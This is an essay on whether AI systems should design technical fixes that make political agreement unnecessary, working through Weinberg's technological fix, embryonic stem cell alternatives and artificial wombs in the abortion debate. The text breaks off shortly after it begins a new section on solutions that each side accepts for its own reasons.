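# Should AI design technical solutions that make political agreement unnecessary?

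## What it means to route around a disagreement

A technological fix is a technology that removes or eases a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term in 1965. One of his most fully developed examples was the chronic water shortage in Southern California. The usual advice was to persuade or force people to use less water, or to keep them from moving there. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) proposed instead to build nuclear plants on the coast that would desalinate seawater cheaply, so that people could go on watering their lawns without anyone having to settle whether they should.

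Routing around a disagreement means changing the available options so that the dispute no longer needs settling, without changing anyone's mind. This is what Weinberg had in mind for water. An AI system that can do technical research could search for such options in many disputes at once. Whether it should is easy to answer when everyone wants the same thing and lacks the means, but much harder when the problem is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about values or goals and not only about facts. Contested problems include research on human embryos, raising animals for meat, and the response to global warming.

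### Persuading, deciding and changing the options

Someone who wants Californians to use less water can try to persuade them. If that works, the dispute ends because people on one side have changed their minds. Persuasion is rarely quick, and it may fail.

A fair procedure, such as a vote, a court ruling or a bargain, doesn't change people's opinions but produces a decision that the losers accept. The 2000 US presidential election ended this way. The result depended on Florida, where the certified count put George W. Bush 537 votes ahead of Al Gore, while more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or too many. Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, imagined giving the count to a panel of disinterested experts. He argued that they would have failed, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a valid vote,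 and an unofficial recount for the *Miami Herald* showed that either man could have won depending on the criteria. The Supreme Court settled the election 36 days after the vote. Most Americans accepted the new president, although more than half of the voters had opposed him and people never agreed on the true tally.

Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture to business administrators, observed that each side in a compromise gives up part of what it wants and later tries to get the rest, so the conflict returns in another form. She preferred solutions in which neither side gives up anything. In her example, she was in a small room in the Harvard library and wanted the window shut, while another reader wanted it open. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied them both, because he only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep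 the north wind off her.

The two readers routed around their disagreement on a very small scale. Neither convinced the other about the window, and neither had to give way. Follett's first rule was to bring the conflict into the open and find out what each side really wants, and she and the other reader found their solution together. Weinberg's desalination plant, by contrast, would have worked just as well if the lawn owner and the conservationist had never spoken.

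The new option can be a legal invention as well as a physical one. *Pielke's Perspective* (Pielke 2015), a collection of columns on science policy, describes two new options that broke political stalemates. One was substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The other was the tradable pollution permit, in the dispute over acid rain.

Changing the options can also mean removing one. Sean Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, recounts a story that Howard Scott, who led an American movement between the wars to replace politicians with engineers, liked to tell about streetcars. In Scott's telling, passengers kept falling from crowded running boards, and laws, policing and public education did little to stop them, so engineers built cars without platforms. This also makes a dispute pointless without changing anyone's mind, but it takes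 away something people had been choosing, so a passenger who liked riding on the outside has a complaint that the owner of a green lawn doesn't have.

### Weinberg's argument

Weinberg argued that a social problem becomes easier to solve if someone can convert it into a technical one, mainly because far fewer people then have to decide anything. A social problem, he reasoned, exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in a way that is bad for society. Solving it means getting many people to behave differently, for instance to have fewer children or to drive more carefully. Each of them has a reason to refuse, since the burden falls on them now and the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others. By comparison, organising the Manhattan Project was simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Engineers can also judge fairly well beforehand whether a device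 will work.

A decade later Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, applied the same reasoning to energy. Supply is in the hands of a few powerful actors and demand in the hands of millions of households, so it is easier to make a power station more efficient than to get everybody to turn off the lights. He added a consideration about freedom. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit saved oil by taking time from every driver, and a more efficient car would have saved oil without taking any. (He granted that the limit probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, which made it a good idea on other grounds.)

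Weinberg's examples vary in how much persuasion the fix replaces. The contraceptive pill requires a woman to stay motivated every day, whereas an intrauterine device (IUD) requires her to agree once. Somebody still has to persuade her that first time, and Weinberg conceded that the IUD dealt with only part of the problem where men measured their standing by the number of their children. Safer cars depend less on persuasion. He took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader the observation that a safer car will cut road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving, and it protects the drunk driver too. His most provocative example was the hydrogen bomb, which he argued had made nobody more tolerant but had made large-scale war so plainly suicidal that leaders drew back from it. He gave weapons designers more credit for peace than the religious leaders who urge people to love their neighbours.

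In August 1965, the harsh police treatment of a Black motorist in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, set off a week of rioting. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces Weinberg's response through his letters. Two days after the riots ended, he wrote to one of President Johnson's science advisers that riots seemed to come at the hottest time of the year, and suggested air-conditioning slum dwellings. Four days later he proposed the idea to the head of the official inquiry, pricing it at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that it might sound cynical, but he hoped to make riots less likely for long enough that deeper social changes could improve matters permanently.

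In his 1966 essay, Weinberg listed air conditioning to prevent riots among his "really fanciful" fixes, next to the happiness pills in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. But he took the idea seriously enough that, as Johnston found, he lobbied the administration for air-conditioned low-income housing in the years that followed. His evidence was thin, consisting of a correlation someone had shown him between hot weather and race riots in India. Even if the correlation was sound, it would help explain when people riot, but hardly what they are angry about.

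Weinberg raised many of the objections himself. He wrote that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable". In physics, a metastable state holds only until something disturbs it enough. The peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was metastable in the short term because an attacker still had a large advantage, and in the long term because the gap between rich and poor nations would remain. He accepted that fixes create new problems and often leave the underlying problem unsolved. He concluded that technology will never replace social engineering, his name for changing behaviour through law, education and moral appeal, but that it can give the social engineer more options and buy time. By the late 1970s he was describing a "band-aid society" that lays one fix over another. His example was the interstate highways, which had helped to ruin the big cities. But he insisted that social reforms have side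 effects too, citing Marxism.

Weinberg conceded that putting a fix into effect takes a political decision, but he gave this too little weight. He thought that about $4 billion a year would pay for enough desalting plants to feed ten million additional people every year, and he suggested taking some of the money from the space programme. His plans grew into a scheme for vast nuclear complexes that would produce fresh water, fertiliser and power together. Johnston reports that the Johnson administration did not pursue the scheme. Weinberg had hoped to avoid having to persuade water users, but he still had to persuade people in Washington, and he failed even though there were far fewer of them, as his argument predicted.

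Weinberg moved between a modest and an ambitious version of the idea. In the modest version, a fix makes a problem easier, but people still have to resolve the rest through politics. In the ambitious version, which he suggested in a 1965 letter to the philosopher Emmanuel Mesthene, every social problem might have a fix that "makes irrelevant the issues of human conflict" underneath it. The concessions in the 1966 essay support the modest version and count heavily against the ambitious one.

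### Facts, interests and values

How a new technology can help with a dispute depends on what the dispute is about, and the water case contains at least three kinds. Engineers might disagree about whether a coastal plant can ever deliver water at under ten cents per thousand gallons, the price Weinberg thought farmers could pay. That is a disagreement about facts, since someone can test the claim. Northern and southern Californians might agree on every fact but have a conflict of interest because both want the same river. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a difference in the outcomes two parties prefer when someone has to distribute a scarce resource. Some critics of Weinberg's approach disagreed with him about values, holding that thrift with water is good in itself and that wasting it weakens people's moral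 fibre.

Technology can do most about disagreements over interests, because these by definition involve scarcity. If the sea supplies enough water for everyone, the north and the south no longer have to compete for it. This holds only for technology that adds to the supply. An aqueduct also brings more water to Los Angeles, but it takes that water from someone else, which Weinberg called stealing.

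Evidence settles some disagreements about facts. A working plant, for example, shows what its water costs. In larger controversies, though, research often fails to bring the sides together. Sarewitz argues that nature is complex enough that each side can find sound evidence for its position, so growing knowledge about nuclear waste or climate change has often come with more political gridlock.

A new technology doesn't directly change people's values. Someone who thinks wasting water is wrong will still think so when the reservoir is full. But the technology may remove the need to turn those values into a rule for everyone, and sometimes that is enough to settle the conflict. Whether it is enough depends on exactly what people objected to, which can only be learned from actual cases. Differing values can also make conflicts over interests more intense, as they did in experimental research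 that Druckman cites. A dispute over a river may therefore be more intense than the shortage alone would explain, and plentiful water may resolve only part of it.

An invention can reduce a political conflict without changing anyone's values, by giving people a choice they didn't have before. A desalination plant does this, whereas a study of desalination only helps people understand the choices they already have. A well-known argument about information therefore doesn't rule out technical help with conflicts over values, though it may seem to. Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". People who see a tornado coming all want to survive, so knowing its path is more or less enough for them to decide what to do, but no comparable information settles what to do about abortion. David Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*,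 concludes that science can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values, and complains that some scientists treat climate change as if it were a tornado. This seems right about information, but it doesn't apply to inventions that give people new choices.

### Four roles for an AI

An AI system could take part in this in several ways, and an objection to one may not apply to another. Suppose a dry county asks for help. The system could list the options, from water meters and rationing to a pipeline and a desalination plant. It could design part of one, such as a cheaper membrane for the desalination plant. It could recommend that the county build the plant. Or it could place the orders and run the pumps itself.

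Pielke draws a comparable distinction between human experts, using the example of a doctor advising the parent of a feverish child. A doctor who sets out the possible treatments and their likely results is an "honest broker". One who hands over a packet of medicine and says to give it to the child is an "issue advocate", who narrows the parent's choice. Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs both, but he criticizes "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert narrows the choice while claiming to offer only technical advice. An AI that lists options resembles the broker and an AI that recommends one resembles the advocate, so the criticism of stealth advocacy applies to AI too.

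Design has no counterpart in the doctor example, because the doctor chooses among medicines that already exist. A design can influence people even if they never use it, so this role is less innocent than it might look beside the other three. Weinberg noticed that a neat solution tends to draw attention to the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. An AI that produces an excellent membrane but no equally careful scheme for sharing water has already influenced the county's choice, whatever it then recommends. Putting a solution to use also raises a question of authority, because the county can ignore a list or a recommendation, but once the plant is running people come to depend on the water.

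This is now a practical matter. In late 2026, AI systems can carry out technical tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Physical inventions such as membranes come more slowly because somebody has to build and test them, whereas a computer can check a proof. But much of the work before that stage is calculation and modelling, which these systems do best.

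### Solar geoengineering

The most ambitious fix now under discussion is solar geoengineering, also known as solar radiation management, which means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Its most discussed form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere, imitating large volcanic eruptions like that of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which briefly cooled the planet. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, a briefing published in November 2025, estimates that about 1°C of lasting cooling would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide as one Pinatubo every year. The particles last only a year or so, so operators would have to keep replacing them, possibly for more than a century. If they stopped, most of the masked warming would arrive within one to two decades. The method would leave the greenhouse gases in place, do nothing about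 ocean acidification, and perhaps make rainfall worse in some regions. Its attraction is the one Weinberg described. Cutting emissions requires nearly everyone to change, while a few governments could inject aerosols. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* also calls the technique potentially quick and cheap.

### Two intuitions

Many people will feel that a good technical fix is the more respectful way to deal with those who disagree. Weinberg asked what right a water expert has to insist that others give up their lawns and swimming pools if there is an alternative. Changing the behaviour of millions usually takes campaigns, laws and penalties, and it treats what people want as the problem. A desalination plant doesn't pressure anyone to change their convictions. This argument is stronger when an AI is involved, because a system able to talk millions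 of people out of their opinions is more alarming than one that designs a desalination membrane and leaves their opinions alone.

The opposite intuition is that a fix can take a decision away from the people it belongs to. The residents of Watts were angry about racism, poverty and the police. Air conditioners might have kept the streets quiet, but officials would then have had less reason to answer those complaints. Johnston concludes that Weinberg's programme, like that of the technocrats before him, bypassed direct democratic involvement in favour of rational elites. Some theories of legitimacy hold that people must be able to defend binding decisions to each other in public. If they are right, making the argument unnecessary is a loss even when the result is good.

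The first intuition fits the lawn owners, who wanted water and would have got it, and the second fits the people of Watts, who wanted better treatment and would have got cooler rooms. But the water dispute also included people who doubted that so many Americans should move to a dry place at all, and who thought the public should decide. Cheap water from the sea would have settled that question against them without anyone having to answer their argument.

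## When a technical fix ends a moral dispute and when it moves it

A technical fix ends a moral dispute if the people who disagreed no longer need a common rule about the issue, even if they still disagree about it. It moves the dispute if they soon need a rule about something else and divide over it for the same reasons. Desalination would probably have ended the quarrel over watering lawns, but it would only have moved the quarrel over how many people should live in a dry place, because each new desalination plant would have let more people settle there.

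Two cases from medicine show how hard it can be to tell whether a technical fix has ended a moral dispute or moved it. Both began with a disagreement about moral status, meaning how much protection a being deserves for its own sake. In one, people hoped to obtain stem cells without destroying embryos, and in the other they hope to end pregnancies without killing fetuses. But an invention has to work before it can end a dispute, and technology solves some problems far more readily than others.

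### Vaccines and reading lessons

In December 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for telling which social problems technology is likely to fix. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, a release from Sarewitz's university, gives them in this form:

1. The technology must largely embody the relationship of cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
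2. People must be able to assess the effects of the fix by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research and development is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in an American health system that they called notoriously dysfunctional. Its benefit is hard to dispute, so doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers can work together. The core of the technology is more than two centuries old, which has long given researchers something definite to improve. Teaching reading has no such core. No method has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective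 even over a century. Applying what researchers learn about reading depends on how teachers are trained, what incentives they work under and how schools operate, which makes better results much harder to get.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for technical progress. Chance plays too large a part for any checklist to guarantee success, and Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard design to improve. They still recommend the rules for screening out unpromising routes. In their mathematical version, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Volta's battery would have failed this test, so a low score means only that success is unlikely.

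A fix can pass all three rules and still leave its opponents unsatisfied. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition since they first appeared. Better vaccines resolved many of the doubts about efficacy and risk, but they did not address the objection of a parent who thinks the state has no business injecting her child. The rule about criteria comes closest to dealing with values. People often disagree about what would count as an improvement on a contested problem, so a technology can succeed by one side's measure and fail by the other's.

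### Solutionism

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, has a different complaint. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he attacks "solutionism", arguing that solutionists presume the problem they are solving instead of investigating it. He thinks technology tends to fail on complicated problems, and also that much of what solutionists set out to remove, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, isn't a problem in the first place.

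One of his examples is online university courses in which hundreds of thousands of students grade each other's work and never meet a teacher. These courses may be a good way to deliver facts, but if education means learning to think critically, the companies behind them have solved a different problem. And because the online courses are cheap, administrators may stop paying for traditional ones.

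Morozov's charge of solutionism is hard to apply fairly, because people who disagree about values will usually also disagree about what the problem is. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, object that he builds the condemnation into the word, so that calling something solutionism replaces showing what is wrong with it. They offer neutral definitions. A techno-fix is a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change people's behavior and requires no new social norms. Techno-solutionism is an outlook, optimistic about science and engineering, whose adherents typically want to change norms substantially. Electric cars are a techno-fix if people go on driving as they did before. A plan to collect data on a whole city to manage it better and create new kinds of community is techno-solutionism,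 and Sætra and Selinger classify geoengineering the same way.

A technology can avoid a disagreement only if it is a techno-fix in their sense. If it works only after a law has forced people to use it, or after they have changed their minds, somebody still has to win the argument. A more modest form of Morozov's charge also applies, because whoever designs a way around a dispute has to guess what people object to, and the guess may be wrong.

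### Stem cells without embryos

Embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, meaning they can give rise to the body's various specialised cells. They keep this ability through many generations in the laboratory, and researchers hoped to use them to treat disease. But the only source was a living human embryo of 100 to 200 cells, and taking the cells destroyed it (President's Council on Bioethics, *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells*, 2005). President Bush had barred federally funded scientists from working on any cell line created after 9 August 2001. By late 2007 Congress had twice passed bills to overturn his policy, and he had vetoed both.

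Both sides of the dispute over embryonic stem cell research wanted the cures. *Getting Stem Cells Right*, a First Things article opposing the use of embryos, calls the medical aims of the research noble. The two sides disagreed about the moral status of the embryo. Some people regarded it as a human being, whom nobody may kill for the benefit of others, and some thought it had a much weaker claim to protection or none.

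William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist on the Council who strongly opposed research on embryos, thought he had found a way past this. The Boston Globe's *New technique eyed in stem-cell debate* (2004) described him travelling the country to win support for it, and he presented it to the Council that December in *Altered Nuclear Transfer as a Morally Acceptable Means* (Hurlbut, 2004). In cloning, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell, after which the egg can develop as an embryo. Hurlbut proposed silencing certain developmental genes in the body cell's nucleus before the transfer. Russo's *Stem cells without embryos?* gives Hurlbut's example, the gene Cdx2. Mouse embryos with a faulty Cdx2 can't form the outer layer that becomes the placenta, so they die at the blastocyst stage, when an embryo is a small hollow ball of cells, but scientists can still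 take stem cells from them.

Hurlbut held that something so disabled would lack the coordinated organisation of an embryo and so would never be one. The President's Council on Bioethics called it a "biological artifact". Hurlbut's letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Altered Nuclear Transfer* (2005), presented the method as a "technological solution" to the moral impasse. *Seeking Consensus*, a defence of the method, makes the political case that if either side simply won the vote, the country would stay bitterly divided and the public support that funds medical research would decline. This is a serious argument for using a technical solution to avoid a disagreement even when a majority could settle it.

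Critics on both sides rejected the idea within months. The biologists Melton, Daley and Jennings called it "a flawed proposal" in the same journal. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *US bioethics council suggests embryo stem cell alternatives*, two of the three research scientists on the 18-member Council "vigorously rejected" the recommendations of its 2005 report on this and other alternatives. Bioethics Today's *New England Journal Editorial*, a blog post hostile to Hurlbut, says the conservative religious scholars who had first celebrated his idea turned against it a few days later.

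An opponent of embryo research might object to Hurlbut's method because the altered egg divides and forms a blastocyst, as an embryo does, and then dies of a defect introduced on purpose. Anyone who believes that human life begins with the first cell can reasonably call this a disabled embryo, and making one to take it apart looks worse than using one that a fertility clinic was about to discard. *Human embryonic stem cells*, a 2008 review, says that the method suits people who believe that fetal life begins when an embryo implants in the womb, but that they don't need it because no blastocyst, altered or not, can develop into a complete human being in a dish. The method therefore worked best for people who had no strong objection to begin with.

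Soon after the Council's report appeared, supporters revised the method. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Production of Pluripotent Stem Cells by Oocyte Assisted Reprogramming* describes a version meant to produce a cell that would be unmistakably different from an embryo from the start and would never mimic one. The revision suggests that the problem with the earlier version was that its product resembled an embryo.

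In October 2005 researchers reported making altered nuclear transfer work in mice. According to Wallace's *Controversy-free stem cells?*, they produced stem cells from blastocysts that could not implant. Hurlbut, who took no part in the experiment, said it gave a scientific basis for a conversation that could resolve the national impasse. The experiment answered the doubt about whether the technique could yield stem cells at all, but the moral dispute was about human embryos. In 2018, *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* judged that nobody had shown altered nuclear transfer to be feasible, presumably meaning in humans, and called it probably the peak of attempts to make an embryo "un-embryo".

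### Skin cells, and what happened to the dispute

In November 2007 scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced that they had put four genes into human skin cells and obtained cells with essentially all the features of embryonic stem cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells requires neither embryos nor eggs. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics at the same university, explained in *Reprogramming the debate* (2007) that the discovery could therefore remove two objections. Opponents of abortion had objected to destroying embryos, and some in the women's movement had objected to giving women drugs so that they could donate eggs for cloning research.

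Hurlbut started with something very like an embryo and tried to change it just enough that it would no longer count as one, so his plan could succeed only if people agreed on what counts as an embryo. Starting with a skin cell doesn't require that agreement, because a skin cell is clearly not an embryo.

Charo also predicted that the discovery would strengthen those who wanted federal money to go only to research without embryos, and weaken the attempts in Congress to overturn Bush's policy. The First Things article uses the discovery this way, arguing that an alternative source "radically undermines" the case for using embryos whatever one thinks of their status. It cites President Clinton's bioethics commission, which had held that destroying embryos was justifiable only if there was no alternative. A good substitute changed the answer for people who had accepted the destruction of embryos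 as a regrettable necessity, while those who saw nothing to regret still had to decide only whether the new cells were as good.

The New Atlantis later observed that the bioethics debates of the Bush years "seem to be over". It is uncertain how much the skin cells contributed to this, because Barack Obama lifted Bush's restriction in March 2009, an ordinary political decision that one side won. The invention probably made defeat easier for the losing side to bear and gave the winners less reason to push for more.

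The philosopher Mark Brown denies that reprogramming cells let scientists avoid the moral question about embryos. In *Moral Complicity in Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (2009), he argued that reprogramming entangles researchers in new kinds of complicity. *No Ethical Bypass of Moral Status in Stem Cell Research* (2013) turns this into a dilemma. Scientists work on reprogrammed cells in a field that also destroys embryos, and Brown thinks this will almost certainly continue. He argues that if embryos have the moral status of human beings, anyone who takes part in research on reprogrammed cells is complicit in killing. If embryos are only precursors of human beings, anyone who favours reprogramming out of concern for embryos is complicit in avoidable harm to patients, who might have had treatments sooner. Brown thinks steps to reduce the complicity may help, but people still have to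 decide what moral status embryos have.

In *Comments on "Moral Complicity in Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Research"*, Byrnes and Furton answer the charge of complicity in killing by arguing that future patients may accept treatments that scientists once checked against embryonic cells, just as parents may give their children vaccines grown in cell lines from fetuses aborted long ago. This comparison defends the patients better than the scientists doing the checking now. *Updated Perspectives on Direct Vascular Cellular Reprogramming*, a 2022 review, described embryonic cells as still necessary in the short term as a standard for judging reprogrammed ones, though it said they might eventually become dispensable.

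Both halves of Brown's dilemma depend on the substitute being imperfect. If scientists no longer needed embryonic cells for comparison, the link to killing would weaken, and if reprogrammed cells were just as good, choosing them would not harm patients. Brown is right that nobody has answered the question of moral status, but far fewer decisions now depend on it, which is what working around a disagreement can realistically achieve.

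The old dispute continues where scientists still want embryos. *Medical embryology and regenerative medicine*, a review from August 2025, says that obtaining embryonic stem cells still requires destroying the embryo and that the ethics remain controversial. National rules range from permissive in the United Kingdom to heavily restrictive in Germany, according to *The Exciting Realities and Possibilities of iPS-Derived Cardiomyocytes* (2023). Reprogramming has also raised questions of its own. *A Brief History of Bioethics in Japan* (2020) asks whether scientists may make sperm and eggs from reprogrammed cells. *Frontier progress and translational challenges of pluripotent differentiation of stem cells*, from April 2025, lists chimeras, which combine cells from different organisms, among the issues that remain contentious.

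Embryo models are the clearest case of a dispute that moved. Biologists can now grow pluripotent stem cells, including reprogrammed ones, into structures that imitate the early development of an embryo. In *Potentiality switches and epistemic uncertainty*, Pereira Daoud, Dondorp and colleagues (2023) describe part of the motive as the hope that these models can resemble an embryo closely enough for useful research but differ enough to avoid the moral argument. These aims conflict, because every improvement that makes a model more informative also makes it more like the embryo people wanted to protect.

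How much this matters depends on why an embryo would deserve protection. Pereira Daoud and her colleagues examine the argument from potential, which holds that an embryo deserves protection because it can become a person. Critics have long replied that an egg and a sperm can also become a person under the right conditions. Defenders answer that an embryo has active potential, a disposition of its own to develop while remaining the same individual, whereas an egg and a sperm have only passive potential, the possibility that outside causes will turn them into something else. Some defenders conclude that an embryo has the full status of a person. Others give it a weaker claim that grows as it develops, and they can accept important research on early embryos.

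If a future embryo model could develop all the way to birth, the argument might cover it as well. The model would have to pass through what Pereira Daoud and colleagues call potentiality switches, points at which it acquires active potential, but nobody yet knows where those are. Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia define an embryo by its capacity to develop, so a good enough model would legally be an embryo there, but not in Spain, which requires fertilisation. Embryo models, which may themselves start as skin cells, have thus brought back the question that reprogramming let people set aside.

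### Artificial wombs and abortion

Philosophers have argued for decades that an artificial womb able to carry a pregnancy from conception to birth could end the abortion debate. No such machine exists. Artificial placentas, which are also called artificial wombs, would keep a very premature baby in fluid for a few weeks until its lungs are ready for ordinary intensive care. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia sustained premature lambs this way for four weeks, at a stage of development comparable to that of a human fetus at 22 to 24 weeks. The developers of these devices don't claim to be building a full artificial womb.

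Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo (2025), in *Artificial Womb Technology and Abortion*, reviewed this literature systematically. They kept 48 articles out of 2,133 records, 34 of them published since the lamb experiment. Put together from the writers who favour replacing abortion with transfer to an artificial womb, the argument runs as follows:

1. Opponents of abortion object to the death of the fetus and not to the end of the pregnancy.
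2. A pregnant woman has a right to stop being pregnant, but no further right that the fetus should die.
3. Transfer ends the pregnancy and keeps the fetus alive.
4. Transfer is about as safe as abortion, widely available, and either affordable or paid for by the state.
5. Other people are willing to adopt the children.
6. Transfer therefore gives each side everything it can rightly demand, and the law may require it in place of abortion.

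Twelve of the articles support replacing abortion in this way and 28 oppose it. The proposal hasn't settled anything among the people who study it, but these counts are a poor guide to who is right. Forty of the 48 articles come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo regard abortion as a fundamental medical right. They also found that Räsänen, Simkulet and Stratman had changed their positions from one article to the next.

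Some opponents of abortion object to more than the death it causes. Anderson, explaining an anti-abortion view, holds that deliberately disconnecting an embryo from its mother is wrong, and would use an artificial womb only for embryos that would otherwise die. Muhsin and co-authors, writing from an Islamic perspective, would reserve the technology for premature babies and perhaps dangerous pregnancies, and don't want anyone to use it to escape the guilt of ending a pregnancy. Davin feared that it would encourage sexual irresponsibility and suggested making it illegal.

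The objection from bodily intrusion is much stronger against the machines now in development than against imaginary ones. Surgeons would have to deliver the fetus by something like a caesarean section at about 22 weeks. Rodger (2020) points out in *Why Ectogestation Is Unlikely to Transform the Abortion Debate* that in most high-income countries at least 90 per cent of abortions take place before the 13th week, and these carry little risk. A woman who would have had an early abortion would instead have to stay pregnant for two or three more months and then undergo major surgery. Pruski and Playford reply that transfer still respects her right to stop being pregnant if its added risks aren't too high. Blackshaw and Rodger (2019) go further, arguing that if the fetus has full moral status, only transfer is permissible, even if it is much more invasive. But people disagree about whether the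 fetus has that status, and if it has little or none, no one has a good reason to make her accept the operation.

Better engineering might one day make transfer early and gentle, but several writers in the review hold that a woman's bodily autonomy includes choosing how her pregnancy ends. Others object that transfer leaves her with a child. Six articles defend a right not to become a biological parent, arguing that people seek abortions mainly to avoid having a child, not just to stop being pregnant. Nine articles oppose this. Some deny that the right exists. Others argue that a pregnant woman is already a biological parent, so abortion only stops her from continuing to be one, or that unwanted parenthood isn't a serious enough harm to justify killing the fetus. This last argument again depends on how much the life of a fetus counts.

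Attempts to avoid the question of moral status by appealing to other rights have had little success. Räsänen argued in 2017 that the genetic parents own the fetus and may together decide that it should die. Mathison and Davis compared the fetus to a historic building, which its owner may not demolish at will. Horn raised a more awkward objection: if genes confer ownership, the genetic parents could force a surrogate mother to continue or end her pregnancy.

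The limited evidence on what women want counts against the proposal. Rodger cites an American study in which women who had had abortions said it was morally unconscionable to give a child up for adoption. He also cites interviews by Leslie Cannold, published in 1995, in which women disliked the idea of an artificial womb whatever they thought of abortion, even when Cannold described it as no riskier or more inconvenient. Some called handing over the child an irresponsible abdication of a mother's duty. Cannold's study predates the working prototypes, and Chatzikonstantinou and Cavolo rightly ask for new research. But adoption is already available, and few women who consider abortion choose it. Rodger doubts that many women would use an artificial womb unless the law gave them no choice, and his doubt carries more weight because he agrees that there is no right to the death of the fetus.

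Those who oppose replacing abortion also worry about who would care for the children. Rodger quotes a figure that about a quarter of pregnancies worldwide end in abortion, so even partial replacement would produce a very large number of infants, many of them premature and fragile. Six articles in the review predict a severe shortage of adoptive parents. Simkulet answered in 2020 that opponents of abortion could adopt the children or pay for their care. Kaczor answered that a child without a home is still better off than a dead one, an argument that would persuade someone who already thinks a fetus is a child.

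Even if all this went well and women chose transfer, people would still have to decide whether anyone may switch the machine off. Rodger and two co-authors call the deliberate killing of a fetus in an artificial womb "gestaticide". The case for allowing it couldn't rest on a woman's right over her body, since her body would no longer be involved. It would look more like the argument about infanticide, which depends on whether a newborn has the kind of mind that gives it a right to life. Bodily autonomy lets people defend abortion without settling what a fetus is. That defence wouldn't apply to switching off an artificial womb, so the disagreement about moral status would be harder to avoid than it is today.

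An artificial womb could also change abortion law without a vote. In Britain and the Netherlands, access to abortion depends partly on viability, the point at which a fetus has a chance of surviving outside the womb. A machine that made viability earlier could shorten the period in which abortion is legal, and a full artificial womb could in principle move viability back to conception. Engineers trying to save premature babies could therefore narrow the right to abortion without meaning to, and the dispute would move to parliament, where legislators could rewrite the rule to prevent this.

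The proposal also has a problem whether transfer is optional or compulsory. If it is optional, abortion stays legal, and people who think abortion is killing will go on opposing it. If it is compulsory, the state has to ban abortion and make women undergo an operation. That is far from a minimal use of political power, so a compulsory artificial womb would not be a techno-fix as Sætra and Selinger define one. Its supporters would first have to win the abortion debate that the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

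### When a dispute ends

Reprogrammed skin cells came much closer to ending a moral dispute than altered nuclear transfer or the artificial womb has. The comparison suggests that a technical fix must meet three conditions to end such a dispute.

A technical fix can end a moral dispute only if the parties object to the means and not to the goal. Opponents of embryo research had nothing against curing disease. But many women who seek an abortion want not to have a child, and a machine that keeps the fetus alive defeats that goal. One way to check is to ask people, and not only those already sympathetic to the fix, whether they would drop their objection if the means changed. Hurlbut said he had consulted widely with scientists, philosophers and religious authorities, but the Boston Globe described a small circle of scientists and conservative ethicists.

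The substitute must also be about as good for the people who were content with the original. Otherwise they are being asked to sacrifice something for a belief they don't hold, and they will want to know why. Reprogrammed cells are close enough to embryonic stem cells for many purposes, and the remaining argument is mostly about the other purposes. By contrast, an operation at 22 weeks of pregnancy is nowhere near as good as taking a few pills at eight weeks.

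Lastly, the substitute mustn't offend anyone as the original did, or in a new way that is just as serious. Altered nuclear transfer failed here because it produced something that many people could still regard as an embryo, and embryo models may fail for the same reason. Transfer to an artificial womb offends some opponents of abortion as well as many of its defenders.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together when the same feature makes the original both useful and objectionable. Stem cells are useful because they can turn into other kinds of cell, and scientists found a way to produce this ability without an embryo. Usefulness is harder to separate from the objection in an embryo model, because biologists want it to develop as an embryo does, and that development is what people think deserves protection. Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughter,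 looks more like the stem cell case, at least for people who object only to the killing. In a dispute over abortion, no machine can satisfy both a woman who wants there to be no child and an opponent who wants the child to live.

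## Solutions that each side accepts for its own reasons

The best argument for having an AI look for technical solutions is that nobody has to give up a conviction. People who disagree can still prefer the same option, each by their own standards, and the AI can look for it without deciding who is right or persuading anyone. An AI that can examine a very large number of options has a better chance of finding one than Follett had in the Harvard library.

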